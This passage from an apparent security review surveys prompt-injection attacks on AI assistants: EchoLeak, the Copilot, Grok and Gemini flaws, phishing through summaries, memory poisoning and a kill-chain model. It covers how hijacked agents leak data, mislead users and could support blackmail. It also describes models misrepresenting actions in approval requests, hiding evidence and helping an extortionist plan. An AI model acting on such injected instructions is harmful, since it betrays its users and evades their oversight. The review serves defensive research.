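Gadgil and colleagues found coding agents harder to corrupt. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep lasting instructions in ordinary text files, and it was difficult to get either agent to overwrite those files by showing it hostile outside content. Gadgil and colleagues tried this only in an initial exploration, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues optimised their payload. An assistant with a memory feature is also supposed to save facts about its user all the time, while Gadgil and colleagues suspect that coding agents treat their instruction files as more privileged. A payload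 already in the files could affect both the current session and later ones, but success varied widely by model and by the attacker's goal.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent stores a malicious rule. In its main example, an imported note tells the agent to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. After the note is deleted, the user asks for a summary in a new session. The agent writes a complete summary that names Harbor Clearing, although the expense record says the money should go to Northstar Travel.

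Across four combinations of agent and model, rules from outside content redirected between 59% and 76% of later decisions. In an average of 55.7% of cases, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed nothing unusual in its recorded steps. These rates cover only cases where the agent had stored the rule. The setup made storing it easy, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

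### The promptware kill chain

In computer security, a kill chain is a breakdown of an attack into stages, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Brodt and colleagues propose one for "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malicious software. It has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the payload enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do things it would normally refuse.
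3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked assistant looks through its context and tools for anything useful.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive for later use.
5. Command and control: the assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other tools, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they were after, such as data or money.

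An attack can skip or merge stages, but command and control requires persistence. Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They found at least 21 that went through four or more stages, though their breakdown by period gives 22. None went through more than five.

Their case-by-case list marks 17 attacks as persistent, but in nine of them the payload stayed in an email, document or other record until a search retrieved it. In six, persistence did not depend on retrieval. One of the remaining two persisted in a code repository, and the other lasted only for a session. The label therefore covers both an unread email and Rehberger's spyware, which was stored in the assistant's memory.

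Only two attacks, Rehberger's and Reprompt, achieved command and control through prompts alone. In Reprompt, a victim clicked a link to Microsoft Copilot, which then kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. Attackers could also get remote control by more conventional means. In a demonstration by Rehberger, an Anthropic agent that could operate a computer visited a web page, downloaded a supposed support tool and ran it. The tool was ordinary malware that gave Rehberger control of the machine. Clearing the assistant's memory would not remove such malware.

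None of the three attacks recorded in 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Most of these attacks are demonstrations that researchers chose to build and publish, so the trend is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what criminals are doing.

### Why persistence matters for coercion

None of the attacks described here threatened the user. Blackmail often takes longer than theft, which can be finished in a single conversation. One chat may contain nothing compromising, but a spyware memory like Rehberger's would collect whatever the user typed until someone removed it. Victims also hesitate, refuse or ask for more time. A payload confined to one conversation is gone once the user closes it, but a stored one could repeat the demand the next day. With remote steering, the attacker could also rewrite the threat to use whatever had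 leaked in the meantime.

Extortion doesn't require the injected instruction to persist. An agent with access to years of email might find enough material in one session, and the attacker could then send the demand from an ordinary email account. Persistence also increases the attacker's risk of discovery, because the planted instruction may remain in a list that the user can inspect and delete, and every further conversation is another chance for the user to notice that something is wrong.

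## How a hijacked assistant collects and leaks compromising material

A blackmailer can't use compromising material that an agent finds in someone's email until that material leaves the account. Whether it can leave depends largely on what else the agent can do.

### The three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when a single agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by looking up the private data and sending it to the attacker.

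An email assistant can meet all three conditions by itself. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant, claims to have the user's permission, and asks it to forward the user's password reset messages and then delete them. Someone who has a reset message can often take over the account.

If the user had connected only a mailbox for newsletters, the assistant might still obey the attacker, but it would find no reset messages to forward. If it worked only on drafts the user had written, the attacker's request would never enter its context. If it couldn't send mail or contact an outside server, it might gather the reset messages and show them to the user, but the attacker would get nothing. Removing one condition stops the theft but may not stop other damage. In the last case, for example, the assistant could still delete the messages.

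Willison listed 17 attacks of this kind on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, and wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route the data took. But there are many such routes. Rehberger's spyware memory leaked chats through the address of an image, and an agent can also leak data through the address of a page it opens or a link it offers the user. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web code that let crafted content leak chats even in Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts the product for extra security. OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

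Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to assistants, encourages people to mix tools from different makers, and no vendor can guarantee that every combination is safe. Sometimes a single tool is enough, as with GitHub's official tool, which could read bug reports that anyone could file, open the user's private code, and propose changes in a public project, where outsiders could read whatever those changes contained.

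An agent with all three capabilities may still resist an attack. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public contest to make an assistant called Fiu reveal the contents of a secrets file by email. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and could reply to messages, although it was instructed not to. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, but the secret never leaked.

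The contest mailbox was easier to defend than a normal one. Fiu's instructions named the file it had to protect, whereas an ordinary mail assistant has no list of the messages that could harm its user. Entrants had few replies to learn from. Around the 500th email, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume of mail suggested a security exercise. Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection after the contest, but suspects that smaller or less capable models would have done worse.

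### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Copilot send data to an outsider, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Copilot searches the user's material for anything relevant to a question, so the attack only required the employee to keep using it until a search brought up the attacker's email.

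The attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context at that moment. This might include other emails or internal documents, depending on what the employee had asked about. Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* that the attacker also needed no account at the company.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use, although it has no known victims.

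### The two leaks of August 2026

Two more leaks became public within days of each other in August 2026. As in EchoLeak, the researchers put their instructions or the outgoing data into a form that the safeguards did not recognise.

The security company Varonis disclosed the first on 18 August. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individuals. When the victim clicked a link to Copilot's own website, Copilot immediately ran a prompt contained in the link, using the victim's account. Closing the tab did not stop it. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email from a connected Gmail inbox and sent the email's contents, including a password, to an outside server. A similar prompt could have searched the victim's files, calendar, earlier Copilot chats and saved memories.

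The attacker's text reached Copilot in the user's prompt, just as a payload does when a visitor unknowingly copies it from a website into a chatbot. A model that ignored all instructions in emails and web pages would still have obeyed the attacker's text.

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it about eight months later, on 18 August. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it, but warns that the outgoing request looked like any other page request from Copilot, so a real attack could have gone unnoticed.

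Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributes the password leak to the enterprise version of Copilot, but Varonis names Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University confirms that the attack did not affect the enterprise version. A separate flaw called SearchLeak did affect the enterprise version. The Next Web reported in June that it could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a Microsoft link. Microsoft had dealt with both flaws, and their similarity may explain the mistake.

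The other leak affected Grok, xAI's assistant. The security company Adversa AI reported it on 20 August in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains the attacker's instructions. Grok then sends the attacker the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with everything the user has typed in that conversation. The demonstration used a chat about the user's health, and Grok showed no warning.

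The attack took only the prompts from one conversation, and only if the user sent Grok to the attacker's page during that conversation, so headlines about stolen "chat histories" overstate its reach. A person who asked for the summary in a new chat would have exposed little. The danger is greater for someone who keeps one long conversation going and, for example, discusses a medical worry before asking about a web article.

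Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix, and did not answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to The Register's questions for *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa AI withheld the working payload to make the attack harder to copy. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the case as a controlled demonstration and not a confirmed mass breach, and nobody has publicly identified a victim.

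The Grok case also shows the value of blocking the routes by which data can leave an assistant. Adversa AI used the same technique on Google's Gemini and got it to produce forbidden content, but the data theft did not work. Adversa AI's lead researcher told The Register that it failed because code running inside Gemini cannot reach outside websites.

### What people confide to assistants

A blackmailer needs information that the victim would pay or follow orders to keep secret, so a stolen password is less useful to a blackmailer than to a thief. People tell chatbots such compromising information, but the evidence of how often they do is indirect.

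*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of its participants' conversations with ChatGPT. The share was 51% for conversations about health and more than half for those about mental health, job searches and email drafting. In job searches and emails, people may give names or their work history to get the task done. Much of this data is probably harmless. The figures are better evidence of how often a conversation could help identify someone than of how often it could embarrass them.

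*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined more intimate conversations between participants and their AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The researchers sorted the donated chats by topic and found that the most revealing ones dealt with subjects such as trauma, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. People who donate their chats know that a stranger will read them, so the most damaging conversations may be missing from the sample.

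Some users tell a chatbot things they would keep from people close to them. One student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had shared insecurities and fears with ChatGPT that would be hard to tell even a close friend. Another had noticed friends and relatives oversharing with chatbots, sometimes treating them as therapists. These are only two people's accounts, but they suggest that a chat log might be more sensitive than a mailbox, because people may be less guarded when no human seems to be reading than when they email someone.

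Accidental leaks show what people tell AI assistants in private. Knutsson (2026) reports in *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* that the app Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of messages. Users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly, how to write a suicide note and how to make methamphetamine. Such logs can have legal as well as social consequences. Bradbury (2026) writes in *Your AI chats could be used in court* that The Washington Post found chat histories had featured in 12 legal cases. An extortionist could therefore threaten to send a log to the police or to the other side in a divorce.

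Mail assistants are different because users mostly give them existing correspondence rather than confide in them. There seems to be no comparable study of how much of that correspondence is compromising. Varonis mentions that its tests turned up shared passwords, reset links and personal information that users had never considered at risk.

A language model can find compromising material quickly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) considers an attacker who has already installed malware on someone's computer. Ransomware gangs often threaten to publish gigabytes of stolen data that may or may not be sensitive, and a model could pick out the sensitive parts. In tests on emails, models identified passwords, card numbers and US social security numbers with fewer false alarms and fewer misses than traditional tools.

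Schneier, a security writer, quotes Anthropic's 2025 account of an extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations and let Claude decide which data to steal and analyse the victims' finances to set the ransoms. The extortionist was Claude's user and could instruct it directly. Someone who hijacked a stranger's assistant would not need malware to reach that person's mail, but would have to direct the whole search through injected text.

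### What turns leaked data into leverage

To use a secret as leverage, an attacker has to know whose it is and how to contact them. It also helps to know whom the victim wants to keep it from. The attacker has to convince the victim that the threat is real, which is easy to do by quoting a line from the stolen material.

The Grok leak would have only partly met these needs. It paired a name and approximate location with the user's own words, but included no email address or phone number. Unless the conversation gave contact details, the attacker would have had to find the person by other means, which is easier if the name is rare.

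A leak from a mailbox is much more useful because it can supply the owner's address, the addresses of colleagues and relatives, and messages that show how they all get on. A calendar adds the names of people the victim is about to meet. An attack like the one Varonis demonstrated could in principle have collected a secret and the contact details of people the attacker could threaten to tell, all at once. EchoLeak exposed company material, which might give an attacker more leverage over the employer than over the employee whose assistant leaked it.

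Leaked prompts are of little use to a blackmailer unless they can be connected to a person. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* describes two leaked datasets from MyLovely.AI, an AI girlfriend service, that together contained 113,000 explicit prompts. Nearly 70,000 were tied to individual user IDs, and the leak contained other identifying information. Malwarebytes, a security company, warned those users to expect sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual material.

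Data can be exposed without a criminal obtaining it. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that an unsecured storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious accessed them. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* presents extortion as a risk but reports no case of it.

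### Extortion based on leaked AI conversations

No publicly known case of extortion began with a prompt injection. The nearest thing to one with AI conversations followed an ordinary database theft.

In September 2024, a hacker broke into Muah.AI, a site where users create AI companions and exchange sexual messages and images with them. The theft exposed 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach*. Many of the addresses appeared to contain real names. Some prompts described child sexual abuse, as 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported, so some users risked prison as well as shame.

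Reports of extortion followed within days. *The muah.ai data breach*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, relays reports that criminals had contacted users who worked in IT and demanded access to their employers' computer systems. Someone with administrator rights at a large company can give a blackmailer access worth far more than any sum they could pay. If the reports are accurate, the criminals were using the leaked prompts to coerce users into providing that access.

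There is little evidence for this. Deccan Herald traces the claim of extortion attempts to a single social media account, and Linklaters identifies neither a victim nor a source. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) says nobody knew whether the extortionists had used people's prompts or just the list of addresses. They could have bluffed with the list alone, by telling everyone on it that their messages were about to become public.

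Confirmation may never come, because the victims have good reason to stay silent. 404 Media tried to contact dozens of people in the data, and none replied. Linklaters also thought it very unlikely that many affected employees would come forward. Extortion that began with an injection would go unreported for the same reason, and a victim might not know how the blackmailer got the material.

The Vastaamo case did not involve AI, but it shows how extortionists can use what people have said in confidence. A hacker stole patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and began extorting the patients when the company refused to pay a ransom of €450,000. DarkOwl's *Stolen, Weaponized, and Sold* reports that the hacker contacted 40,000 patients in October 2020. Each had 24 hours to pay €200 in bitcoin, after which the demand rose to €500 for another 48 hours. The threat was credible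 because the hacker had already posted 300 patients' transcripts on a public forum.

*A faceless hacker stole my therapy notes* describes how one patient, Meri-Tuuli Auer, received an email that included her full name and social security number and showed that the sender knew about her therapy. In April 2024, a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of stealing the records, which by this account belonged to 33,000 people. Kivimäki appealed.

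The same extortion message could go to every Vastaamo patient, with only the personal details changed, because the therapy records were compromising enough on their own. A long chat with an assistant about trauma or suicidal thoughts could be just as useful to an extortionist.

A database is still a more efficient target than an assistant. The Muah.AI hacker obtained data on 1.9 million accounts in one break-in, whereas an injection exposes only the people whose assistants read and follow it. A hijacked assistant is more useful against a chosen victim because it can search that person's mail, files and chats, even if they have never used a badly secured companion site.

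## How a hijacked assistant deceives or intimidates its user

An attacker can use an assistant against someone just by getting it to include a false warning or a dangerous link in an answer. The attacker doesn't need to get any data out of the assistant.

### Why the usual warning signs are missing

Many people have learned to check an unexpected email's sender address, where its links lead, and whether its wording is odd. Mail filters remove many phishing messages before anyone sees them. These defenses are much less useful when the message comes through an assistant. The original email or web page can look harmless because the attacker has hidden the malicious instructions in it, for instance as white text on a white background. The user first sees a false warning in the assistant's reply, in the same format and tone as everything else the assistant writes.

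Someone who receives an unsolicited email wonders whether it is safe, while someone who has given an agent a job mainly wants to know whether it is done, according to *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that people tend to check the output of automated systems too little, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that users might trust a search engine's answer more than a phishing email, partly because chatbots write confidently and cite sources.

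A hijacked assistant can mislead or frighten its user in four main ways:

- **False or slanted summaries** misrepresent a document or a set of search results. The user only has to believe the summary for the attack to work.
- **Planted links and fake security alerts** try to get the user to do something, such as sign in to a website, call a number or run a command.
- **Misleading requests for approval** describe a harmful action as a harmless one, so that the user authorises it.
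- **Hostile or frightening output** is meant to upset the user, and might also pressure them into doing something.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Greshake and colleagues tested several of these on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot. The Edge browser could open Bing Chat in a sidebar, where the chatbot read whatever page the user was viewing. The researchers put payloads in page code that the browser doesn't display, and played the user themselves.

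One payload contained an instruction for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no suggestions for how to do it. In one session, the researcher asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the researcher's plans and work. When the researcher claimed to be a journalist, it asked what they wrote about and whether they used a pen name. After learning a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community related to their interests. The link contained a scrambled version of the name, so clicking it could have sent the name to the attacker.

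If the user did not give a name at first, Bing Chat could ask again later. Greshake and colleagues imagined a government planting such a payload on pages that whistle-blowers or certain journalists were likely to visit. The same method could help a blackmailer who has compromising text but doesn't know who wrote it.

Another payload made Bing Chat tell the user they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to verify their account. Bing Chat added on its own that the offer would soon expire. When instructed only to get the user to follow a link, it presented the link as an urgent security update for Edge. Greshake and colleagues thought that placing a malicious link among an answer's ordinary suggestions for further reading was arguably more dangerous, because the result would look completely normal.

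They also got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly and to slant its answers. The payload for slanting answers described a conservative or liberal user and told Bing Chat to agree with that person. The payload named no political topics, but the slant often appeared across several topics and lasted throughout the chat. The Guardian's *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* describes a commercial use of the same idea, in which hidden text on a page can make ChatGPT assess a product positively despite bad reviews on that page.

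The Bing Chat sessions show what the chatbot could be made to do, but not how often the attacks worked or whether a real user would have answered the questions. Bing Chat's safeguards were also weak by current standards. It ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini on the web and on phones, as well as the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. In most of their tests, they sent the victim a calendar invitation with malicious instructions in its title and waited for the victim to ask the assistant about upcoming events.

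Whether a stranger's invitation appears in someone's calendar depends on their settings. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to have kept the default, and pointed out that the attacker might be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, boss or former friend. Such an attacker may care more about frightening or watching the victim than about money.

Gemini gives parts of its work to specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for smart home devices. Google did not allow these agents to start each other, but the main model that coordinates them could see everything they returned. The title of the invitation therefore reached the main model, with an instruction to act once the user said something like "thanks".

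In the harshest test, the victim asked Google Assistant about their meetings. It read out a false medical diagnosis and a string of abuse, and urged the victim to kill themselves. This was an attempt to distress the victim, but it wasn't coercion because it came with no demand. The attacker had written the whole speech, so the test doesn't show that Google Assistant would make up threats of its own.

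In another test, when the user thanked Gemini, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project that the attacker had chosen and linked to the project's page. Nassi and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could link to a fake sign-in page instead, but they did not demonstrate phishing separately.

Other invitations made Gemini turn on the boiler, open the windows or switch on the lights in the victim's home. One started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim to the attacker. None of the tests combined a threat with a physical effect, though a victim might well take a threat more seriously if the lights then came on by themselves.

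Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each scenario with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of its scores for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores for the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the user has to do. The table shows the scenarios most relevant to deception and intimidation.

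| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Promoting an investment | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Likely | Very high |
| Opening the windows | Critical | Very likely | Critical |
| Turning on the boiler or lights | Moderate | Very likely | High |

Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high risk or worse. But a "likely" rating means that the attack is easy to carry out, not that it happens often or that users fall for it. Phishing scored zero for user interaction because the victim has to hand over their own details. It was still rated likely because its other five scores were high, so the rating understates the attacker's main obstacle.

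Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it then reran the original attacks and many variations to check these defences. It called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had recorded the attacks working on its live products, using their own accounts. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they proposed would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they based this estimate on rescoring the risks rather than on testing Google's fixes.

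### Phishing through summaries

People often ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, which makes them less likely to notice when something in the summary has no basis in the original. Three demonstrations in 2025 and 2026 exploited this.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The attacker sends an email with invisible text that tells Gemini to add a warning to its summary. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", the summary includes a warning that their Gmail password has been compromised and a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. Calling the number also puts the victim in touch with a person who can answer their doubts and keep up the pressure.

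Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim would have to ask for a summary and then act on it. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and this one worked despite the measures Google had since published. A journalist at Startup Daily also reproduced the attack. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of the attack in real use.

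In 2025, the security company CloudSEK demonstrated an attack based on ClickFix, a trick in which criminals persuade people to infect their own computers by following a few simple steps. CloudSEK hid such steps in a web page, repeated them dozens of times, and added an instruction to output nothing else. Sider.ai, a commercial summarising tool, then gave the user instructions to paste a command into Windows and run it. A summarising extension that CloudSEK built gave the same result.

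Criminals could use this method to get people to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. CloudSEK used a harmless command in its test and did not ask anyone outside the company to follow the steps. It writes that most summaries contained only the planted steps, but gives no figures. Some also mentioned the page's visible subject, medical research, which would have made the instructions look out of place. CloudSEK concludes that any summariser that reads raw web code is vulnerable. That is a lot to infer from a few tools, and the company acknowledges elsewhere that other models might behave differently.

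*ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026 by Permiso, another security company, describes a similar attack on ChatGPT. The user opens a web page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT produces a genuine summary, followed by a notice that someone has added a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. The link leads to a site the attacker controls, and nothing in the reply indicates that the notice came from the web page. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Permiso had shown in March that a malicious email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summaries.

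The genuine summary probably makes the notice more convincing, since the assistant has just done what the user asked. The notice is also plausible because companies do send alerts about new devices. Permiso got the same result with a GitHub page and an ordinary page it had made, and says the weakness was in how ChatGPT displayed the content, not in Firefox.

In another version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code from the attacker's server. A user who scans it moves from the computer to a phone and loses the computer's protections, such as its list of blocked sites or a password manager's warning that the address is wrong. Displaying the image also sent the user's internet address and browser details to the attacker, even if the user ignored the code. This would confirm that a particular target had read the page through ChatGPT, which could help the attacker plan a second approach.

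Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI could not reproduce it from that report. It classed a more detailed report first as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an issue someone had already reported. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* reported no sign of a fix when it was published.

Permiso and CloudSEK both sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Their screenshots are good evidence that the attacks worked on the products they tested, but neither company tested whether members of the public would follow the instructions.

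### Misleading requests for approval

Many agents ask the user for permission before they do something sensitive, and Google's response to the calendar attacks relied partly on such requests. These requests protect the user only if they describe the action accurately. If a hijacked agent writes the description itself, it can ask for permission to "update your meeting settings" when it is about to share the whole calendar with an outsider.

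*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists this among the ways to get around human approval and gives an example in which a sensitive action appears on the screen as a harmless task. Developers can make the trick harder by having ordinary software, which the attacker's text cannot influence, display the exact recipient and the data to be sent, but the user still has to read what it displays.

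An attacker may also want the agent to act without asking the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses attacks from a public competition, found payloads containing instructions for the agent to act silently and hide the evidence.

Users may pay little attention even to an agent's accurate requests once it has done well many times. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee agents, first in a study of 12 people's everyday use and then in an experiment in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. Participants in the first study could describe occasions when they had checked an agent's work less carefully, but they often had not noticed at the time. A user who doesn't notice this lapse might approve a misleading request without feeling careless. The study was small and involved no attacker.

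### Whether users notice a hijacked assistant

Li and colleagues tested this with 303 participants. They built a realistic workplace with a mail program, CVs and a code repository, and gave people jobs such as choosing the best candidate for a position. The agent helping them was under attack in all nine scenarios. Five attacks corrupted what the agent read, three corrupted its memory and one corrupted its tools. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's hiring advice. In another, a malicious email made the agent steal data and delete the evidence.

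About 26 participants (8.6%) noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Yet 75.3% had said they were confident in their ability to notice AI risks. Technical experts often did worse than others, apparently because they paid more attention to whether the agent's process looked right than to the content. People who already tended to doubt the agent and judge for themselves noticed more.

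Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, perhaps because a product that displays warnings seems carefully designed. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and gave the user a quick way to check the problem.

The low detection rate is a reason not to rely on users to catch these attacks, but the rate depends on the scenarios. Even an attentive person has little to notice when an agent deletes the evidence, while a sudden demand to call a phone number would be more conspicuous. Participants were also working with other people's CVs and mail, and might have looked harder if their own money or reputation had been at stake.

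### What people tell a manipulative chatbot

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether people would answer a chatbot that seeks personal information, as Bing Chat did when it tried to learn a journalist's name. The 502 participants believed that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Each talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open-weight models with four sets of developer's instructions. After the conversation, the researchers explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

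The table describes the four types of chatbot. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, and a researcher who checked 60 conversations largely agreed with the counts.

| Type | What the chatbot did | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Fewest | Low |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal information | Most, about the same as user-benefit | High |
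| User-benefit | Helped with the user's request, then asked | Most, about the same as direct | High |
| Reciprocal | Also offered sympathy, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality | More than benign, fewer than direct | Lowest of the three malicious types |

In a study by Zhan and colleagues, more than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data. Another group received a form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat, and only 24% provided any. People also gave the chatbots fuller answers, often with stories about their lives.

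The friendly approach of the reciprocal chatbots may be the most useful to an attacker. It collected fewer details than the direct approach, but a larger share of those details seems to have been true. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones and were no more likely to report giving them false information. Of 40 people whose answers the researchers confirmed to be fake, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to a reciprocal one.

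Most of that information would be of little use for blackmail. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions or income. However, the conversations were short, and the chatbots were trying to collect personal data in general, not secrets.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied a slower kind of manipulation, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim before asking for anything. Participants talked to a human and to a language model that followed the same instructions. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, a significantly higher share than for the human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of 22 participants could tell which. Because the model had seemed like a person during the conversations, the experiment shows how persuasive a model can be but doesn't measure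 how far people trust an AI assistant.

The chatbots in both experiments were malicious by design. Their makers wrote the main instructions and kept control throughout the conversation. An attacker has to take control of an ordinary assistant through an email or a web page, and the assistant may ignore the payload or return to normal after one reply. Zhan and colleagues found that their models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data, and had to give them roles such as a detective to get around this. A newer model that reads the same request in a stranger's email might well refuse.

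A poisoned memory like the ones Rehberger planted in ChatGPT would make a hijacked assistant more like these chatbots, since it could in principle keep the assistant asking personal questions for weeks. Nobody seems to have tested this on real users.

The findings about people probably carry over better than those about the models. Someone who answers a sympathetic question from an unfamiliar chatbot may be at least as willing to answer one from an assistant they use every day. But familiarity could also help the user notice that the assistant had never asked such things before. A hijacked assistant with access to someone's mail would not need to ask for much of what Zhan and colleagues' chatbots collected, so questions would mainly help it learn things the user had never written down.

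None of this research measured how people respond to threats from an assistant. Unlike deception, which works best when the user notices nothing unusual, a threat works only if the user notices and believes it. A user might immediately stop trusting an assistant that suddenly turned hostile. They might also dismiss the threat as a malfunction, unless it included something only a person with access to their private life could know.

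## Whether a hijacked assistant could carry out blackmail or extortion

Suppose a company director uses an agent to handle email and files, and an attacker sends the director a message containing a payload. To blackmail the director on the attacker's behalf, the agent would have to complete six steps:

1. Find something damaging, such as messages about an affair or a hidden debt.
2. Recognise that it is damaging, and to whom.
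3. Choose whom to threaten. This could be the director, but also the lover or the company.
4. Write the threat.
5. Deliver it, either in its own replies or by sending a message.
6. Get the money, or whatever else the attacker wants, to the attacker.

The attacker could also have the agent lock the director's files and demand payment for the key, as ransomware gangs do. The files would have to be important, but they wouldn't have to be secret. But the agent would need to be able to run code or rewrite files, which a simple mail assistant can't do.

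AI systems have already done most of these things, some in real crimes and some in tests. In nearly every case, the AI was working for the person who had set it up or pursuing a goal it had been given, with no prompt injection involved. It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an agent following instructions in a stranger's email.

### Finding damaging material and judging its value

The best evidence for injection concerns the first step, obtaining private data. Researchers used EchoLeak and the Copilot Personal flaw to make an assistant retrieve private data and send it to an outsider. The email that Varonis retrieved contained a password, whose value is obvious, but a message about a debt is useful to a blackmailer only if the victim needs to hide the debt from a particular person.

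The best evidence that a model can make this kind of judgement comes from a real crime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used the coding agent Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations. In the agent's instruction file, the criminal falsely claimed to be a security tester working under official contracts. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break into networks, and sorted the stolen records.

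Claude Code then wrote "profit plans" that listed ways to make money from the same data. The criminal could threaten the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or threaten the individuals whose details were in it. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one plan, the victim organisation had a list of donors, and one option was to threaten the largest donors with disclosure. Claude Code was therefore working out who a disclosure would hurt and which of them to approach, which are the second and third steps.

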